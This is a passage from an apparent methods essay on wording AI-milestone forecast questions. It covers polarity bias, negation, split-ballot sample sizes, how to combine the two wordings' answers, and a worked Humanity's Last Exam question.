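Cost limits cause disputes too. In Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which concerned an earlier ARC benchmark, a trader argued for No because OpenAI's o3 had far exceeded the cost limit when it passed 85%. ARC Prize's current testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but the Astra runs it reported in September cost about $17,000 to $50,000. A question that counted only scores obtained under the policy would be hard to settle.

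Published scores may also change. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The criteria therefore need a date for reading the score as well as a deadline for publishing it.

For the running example, the writer can avoid most of these problems by asking about a single number:

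- A: "Will the highest qualifying score on Humanity's Last Exam, as of 31 December 2027, be 80% or more?"
- Not A: "Will the highest qualifying score on Humanity's Last Exam, as of 31 December 2027, be below 80%?"

Anthropic has already published a score of 74.2%, so there will be a highest score even if developers stop using the exam. If two harnesses give different scores, the higher one counts. The highest score must be either below 80% or at least 80%, so exactly one question must resolve Yes.

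### Wording the negation

The most common logical mistake in milestone questions is probably negating "any" incorrectly. The negation of "any model reaches 80%" is "every model stays below 80%", not "some model stays below 80%", which will be true as long as anyone keeps an old model running.

Milestones with several parts also need care, because a statement and its reversed version can both be false. Hill and Roberts asked Chinese respondents whether genetically modified crops would raise yields, improve food quality and extend shelf life. Their reversed statement was that the crops would do none of these things. If the crops raised yields but did not extend shelf life, both statements would be false. Asking whether an AI system will "write and perform" a hit song raises the same problem, because a system might do only one.

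Even a logically exact negation can fail if people overlook the "not". Suppose that a share r of respondents do so, and that everyone is otherwise coherent and gives the event a probability p. The average answer to the negated question is

(1 − r)(1 − p) + rp = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1)

so the polarity gap is r(2p − 1). If one respondent in ten misreads the question, the gap is +0.08 for an event with a probability of 0.90, zero for one at 0.50, and −0.08 for one at 0.10. A lean towards the named outcome would be positive in all three cases. An organisation can therefore look for misreading by comparing likely milestones with unlikely ones.

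No one seems to have measured how many forecasters overlook a "not" in a milestone question. The nearest evidence comes from Hill and Roberts, who printed most of their English negations in capitals, as "DID NOT", and still found large differences between opposite wordings. Overlooking a "not" also can't explain the 46-point difference on cuts to food stamps, where the statements said "more than" and "less than". When Hill and Roberts asked again in 2020, the difference was still 32 points. Removing "not" is a sensible precaution, but it won't necessarily remove the difference.

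When the milestone is a threshold on a numerical scale, "stay below 80%" is better than "not reach 80%" because it has no "not" to overlook and makes the meaning of a Yes clear. But "stay" suggests that things will continue as they are, which might make the outcome seem more likely, and it stops making sense if a model passes 80% while the survey is open. "Be below 80%" avoids both problems.

Many milestones have no such neutral opposite. The exact opposite of "Will a regulator license an AI system to prescribe medicines by 2030?" is "Will it still be the case at the end of 2030 that no regulator has licensed ...?", which is clumsy. "Will regulators refuse to license ...?" is simpler but inexact, because a regulator that never receives an application hasn't refused one. The organisation could use the exact wording and print "no" in bold. For a scale, it could also give a third random group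 the "not reach" wording and compare their answers with the "below" group's to see how much the choice of words matters.

### Four remedies

A survey organisation can randomly assign half of its respondents to each wording. If both groups lean equally strongly towards the outcome named in their question, averaging the two implied probabilities cancels the lean, although errors about progress remain. Of the four remedies, only this one measures the polarity gap. Hill and Roberts showed that it is practical, though not on AI milestones.

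Hill and Roberts point out that pooling all the answers gives a correct average only if each wording has the same number of respondents. If a share s of a group receives the event wording and the lean is b, the pooled estimate is wrong by b(2s − 1). For a lean of 5 points, a 60 to 40 split gives an error of 1 point, but if eight of ten robotics researchers happen to get the event wording, the error for that group is 3 points. The organisation should therefore average the answers within each wording first, then average the two results.

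An organisation can instead name both outcomes in one question. McKenzie did this with two illnesses, and it made answers more coherent. A milestone question could read, "Divide 100% between these outcomes: the highest score is 80% or more; the highest score is below 80%." This works for a single forecaster or a panel too small to split, such as one of 20. It won't show whether the wording still biases the answers, since they must sum to 100%.

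A question that names both outcomes still has to list one first. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, used a similar format in 2020, asking which of two opposite statements was more likely to be true and then how confident the respondent was. Hill and Roberts criticise it for always listing the statements in the same order. The survey did randomise the order of the confidence options. In ten of the twelve groups that Hill and Roberts list, a higher percentage of people chose "extremely" when it came first, and in the other two the percentage was the same. Among people who said that Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, it rose from 24% to 32%. A milestone survey should therefore randomise which outcome comes first.

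Hill and Roberts also warn that multiple-choice questions take more effort to answer and that the answers depend heavily on the options listed. They compared adjusted true/false answers about three political rumours with multiple-choice answers, and neither format consistently produced less belief in the rumours. A complementary pair has only two possible options, so it largely avoids the problem of choosing which alternatives to list.

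Asking forecasters to predict the score itself avoids polarity. A forecaster can give her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the highest score at the end of 2027, or divide 100% among several score bands, and neither format has a Yes answer to favour. The organisation can then work out the probability of reaching 80%, or any other threshold. This seems the best format for benchmark scores, as long as the organisation doesn't ask for the distribution as a series of "at least" questions, which would reintroduce polarity.

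Bands also have problems, including the pull towards equal shares. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* divided the possible scores into ten bands. At one point the prices of the five bands from 50% upwards added up to 25.5%, while a yes/no market on whether the top score would reach 50% stood at 16%. Manifold traders established in a discussion of the yes/no question that it too counted only entries for the Top Score Prize, so the two markets apparently gave different probabilities to the same event. Few people traded the bands, and correcting a price of 1.6% earns a trader very little, so experts might do better. But the example shows that the format can still affect the answer when a question avoids yes/no polarity.

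A question that asks when a milestone will be reached needs an option for "never". In Manifold's question on when a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, "before January 2029" was priced at 91% and "any time after" at 7%. The missing 2 points could be noise, or they could reflect traders who thought no model would ever reach 50%. A writer who divides scores into bands should also specify which band includes a boundary score. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* puts a score of exactly 10% in the higher band.

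The last remedy is to keep one wording and use past results to correct the forecasts. If a panel's probabilities for "Will AI reach ...?" have been 6 points too low on average, the organisation adds 6 points to the next set. This preserves comparisons with earlier surveys, and it is the only remedy that can also correct forecasters' misjudgments of AI progress.

This correction needs a long record, however. For questions with probabilities near 50%, the standard error of the average error is about 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of independent questions. With 100 questions it is 5 points, so the organisation could hardly tell a real 6-point error from luck. With 400 it is 2.5 points, but few panels have 400 resolved questions about AI, and many of those would depend on the same few models. Forecasters' errors about AI have also varied by subject and year, so an old correction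 could make new forecasts worse.

An organisation that surveys several hundred experts should probably randomise which wording each expert sees, and ask for distributions over benchmark scores. With a small panel, it would be better to name both outcomes in each question. Using past results to correct the forecasts looks too unreliable as the only method.

### How many respondents a split ballot needs

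The number of people needed for each wording depends on the smallest gap that the organisation wants to detect. With a standard deviation of σ among individual answers and a polarity gap of g, both in percentage points,

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / g²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (the power). For a gap of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392. The organisation needs about 392 respondents for each wording, or 784 altogether.

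Most expert panels are smaller. With the same standard deviation and power, they can detect these gaps:

| Total respondents | For each wording | Smallest detectable gap | Lean, if equal under both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 14.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 100 | 9.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 300 | 150 | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 200 | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |

With a panel of a few hundred, the organisation would therefore probably detect a gap of 14 points, roughly what Hill and Roberts's average American bias implies, but might well miss a gap of 5. If it finds no gap, it should report the range of gaps consistent with the data rather than claim that wording has no effect.

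Disagreement among AI researchers makes a gap between wordings harder to detect. If the standard deviation is about 33 points, as estimated for AI Impacts' survey, the organisation would need about 680 people per wording to detect a 5-point gap. With the roughly 430 people it could have assigned to each wording, it would have about a 60% chance of detecting a gap that size.

Asking more questions is usually easier than finding more experts. Suppose 300 people each answer ten questions, and a computer randomises the wording separately for each person and question. An optimist will raise the average on questions where she gets the event wording and lower it where she gets the negation, so her optimism largely cancels. If people's leans are similar, the smallest detectable average gap falls from 8.1 points to about 8.1/√10, or 2.6. Giving each person the same polarity throughout loses most of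 this advantage, because an optimist's errors all push the gap the same way. With separate randomisation, however, respondents see both wordings in one survey, and some may not notice the switch.

An average over ten questions could hide opposite gaps on different milestones, so the organisation should also look at the results for each question, even if those results are imprecise.

Asking everyone both versions could save money, but it can hide a lean caused by the wording. If the sum of a person's two answers had a standard deviation of only 10 points, about 32 people would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. But someone who has just given 60% to "80% or more" can subtract and give 40% to "below 80%". Her answers then show no gap, even if her 60% included a 5-point lean. Many of Windschitl's students may have done the same.

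An organisation that wants each person to answer both versions of a question can randomise which comes first. The first answers then form an ordinary split ballot, and comparing them with the second answers shows how many people are consistent. Leaving a few weeks between the versions would make people less likely to remember their first answer, but a new model might come out in the meantime and change their forecasts.

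### Combining the two answers

The organisation then has to combine the two averages into one forecast. Suppose one group's average probability for an event is 0.03, and the other group's average probability for its negation is 0.90. The second average implies a probability of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for the event. The arithmetic mean of 0.03 and 0.10 is 0.065.

The alternative is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. Averaging the log-odds of two probabilities is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of their odds. A probability of 0.03 means odds of about 32.3 to 1 against, and 0.10 means 9 to 1 against. The square root of 32.3 × 9 is about 17.1, and odds of 17.1 to 1 against correspond to a probability of 1/18.1, or about 0.055.

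| Forecast for the event | Forecast for its negation | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

The choice makes no practical difference in the middle of the probability scale, but for rare events it can change the forecast fivefold. That would matter to a company deciding whether a dangerous capability is likely enough to justify expensive precautions.

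Which mean is right depends on how the lean works. If people add the same number of percentage points to whichever outcome the question names, the arithmetic mean cancels the lean exactly. If they multiply the odds of the named outcome by some factor k, the event question gives k times the correct odds, the negated question implies the correct odds divided by k, and the log-odds mean cancels the two factors. The lean can't be a constant number of points near the ends of the scale. In the example of 0.03 and 0.90, people would be subtracting 3.5 points from the named outcome, which is impossible for an event with a 2% chance. The log-odds mean is therefore more plausible for very unlikely milestones, though nobody seems to have compared the two methods on polarity pairs.

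Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure also leads to the log-odds mean. If a forecaster gives 0.03 to an event and 0.90 to its negation, the trader in their model secures the largest guaranteed profit, about 0.022, by moving the price of the event to about 0.055. That profit is more than twice their threshold for inconsistency. However, this result is about betting profit, and making language models consistent in this way did not reliably improve their forecasts.

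If the organisation used the log-odds mean to combine individual answers, a single answer of 0% would make the whole result zero, because a probability of zero has infinite odds against it. The organisation can avoid this problem by taking the ordinary average within each wording and using the log-odds mean only to combine the two averages.

### Balancing a set of questions

A set of milestone questions can be unbalanced even if each question is well written. Accrue's market belongs to a series with thresholds of 30%, 35%, 45% and 55%, and in every market Yes means a higher score. A reader of forecasts for such a series therefore can't tell optimism about AI from a lean towards Yes.

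If a random half of the questions are reversed, a consistent lean toward one answer largely cancels out in the average. A 5-point lean toward Yes, for example, raises the implied probability of progress on half of the questions and lowers it on the other half. Each individual forecast is still 5 points out, so a milestone that matters on its own still needs a split ballot. The reversed questions should be chosen at random because, if the writer reverses only those about milestones that look unlikely, Yes becomes the expected answer throughout, and forecasters may learn to give high numbers without thinking.

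Balancing Yes and No resolutions is a separate goal from balancing the wording, but reversing a random half of the questions tends to produce equal numbers of each resolution, whatever the rate of progress. Suppose AI reaches 70 of 100 milestones. If every question asks whether AI will reach a milestone, 70 resolve Yes. If the writer reverses a random 50 to ask whether AI will fail to reach the milestone, about 35 of the unchanged questions and 15 of the reversed ones resolve Yes, for a total of about 50.

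Equal numbers of Yes and No resolutions don't show that the wording is balanced. A writer could reach equal numbers by choosing harder thresholds without reversing any questions, and Yes would still always mean progress. Aiming for equal numbers also encourages writers to drop milestones that are very likely or very unlikely, which may be the ones governments most need to know about.

Having equal numbers of Yes and No resolutions does help when comparing forecasters. In a set where 70% of the questions resolve Yes, someone who answers 0.70 every time gets a Brier score of 0.21 without reading the questions. If the wording of each question is reversed or kept at random, with equal probability, the best constant answer is 0.50, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows only that AI usually reaches its milestones can still score 0.21, but she has to read each question to see which answer means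 the milestone was reached.

### The running example in full

Both versions of the rewritten question should carry the same criteria:

- The exam is the set of 2,500 questions that Scale AI finalised in April 2025, including those with images. Scores on the text-only part, on HLE-Diamond or on *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition on which models do better, do not qualify.
- A score qualifies if Scale AI or the model's developer publishes it by 31 December 2027. The tester may use any tools, harness, reasoning setting and budget. The warning from Zoom that the official leaderboard leaves out tools is the reason for accepting developers' figures.
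- The organiser reads the scores on 31 January 2028. Corrections up to that day count, and withdrawn scores do not.
- A published figure of exactly 80% counts as "80% or more", and the organiser does no rounding.
- If testers stop using the exam, the highest qualifying score already published decides both questions.

Suppose a computer assigns 150 experts the question "Will the highest qualifying score be 80% or more?" and another 150 the question "Will the highest qualifying score be below 80%?" The averages are 60% and 50%, so the polarity gap is 10 points and the combined forecast is 55%. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 16 points. The organisation can publish 55% as its headline forecast, with the two original averages beside it.

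A report on such a survey should include:

- the full text of both questions, with the criteria and the default
- how the organisation assigned the wordings, and how many people answered each
- the mean and median for each wording, before any conversion
- the polarity gap and its 95% interval
- the combined forecast, and whether it is an arithmetic or a log-odds mean
- for a set of questions, how many have Yes as the progress outcome and, later, how many resolved Yes
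- any change of wording since the previous survey
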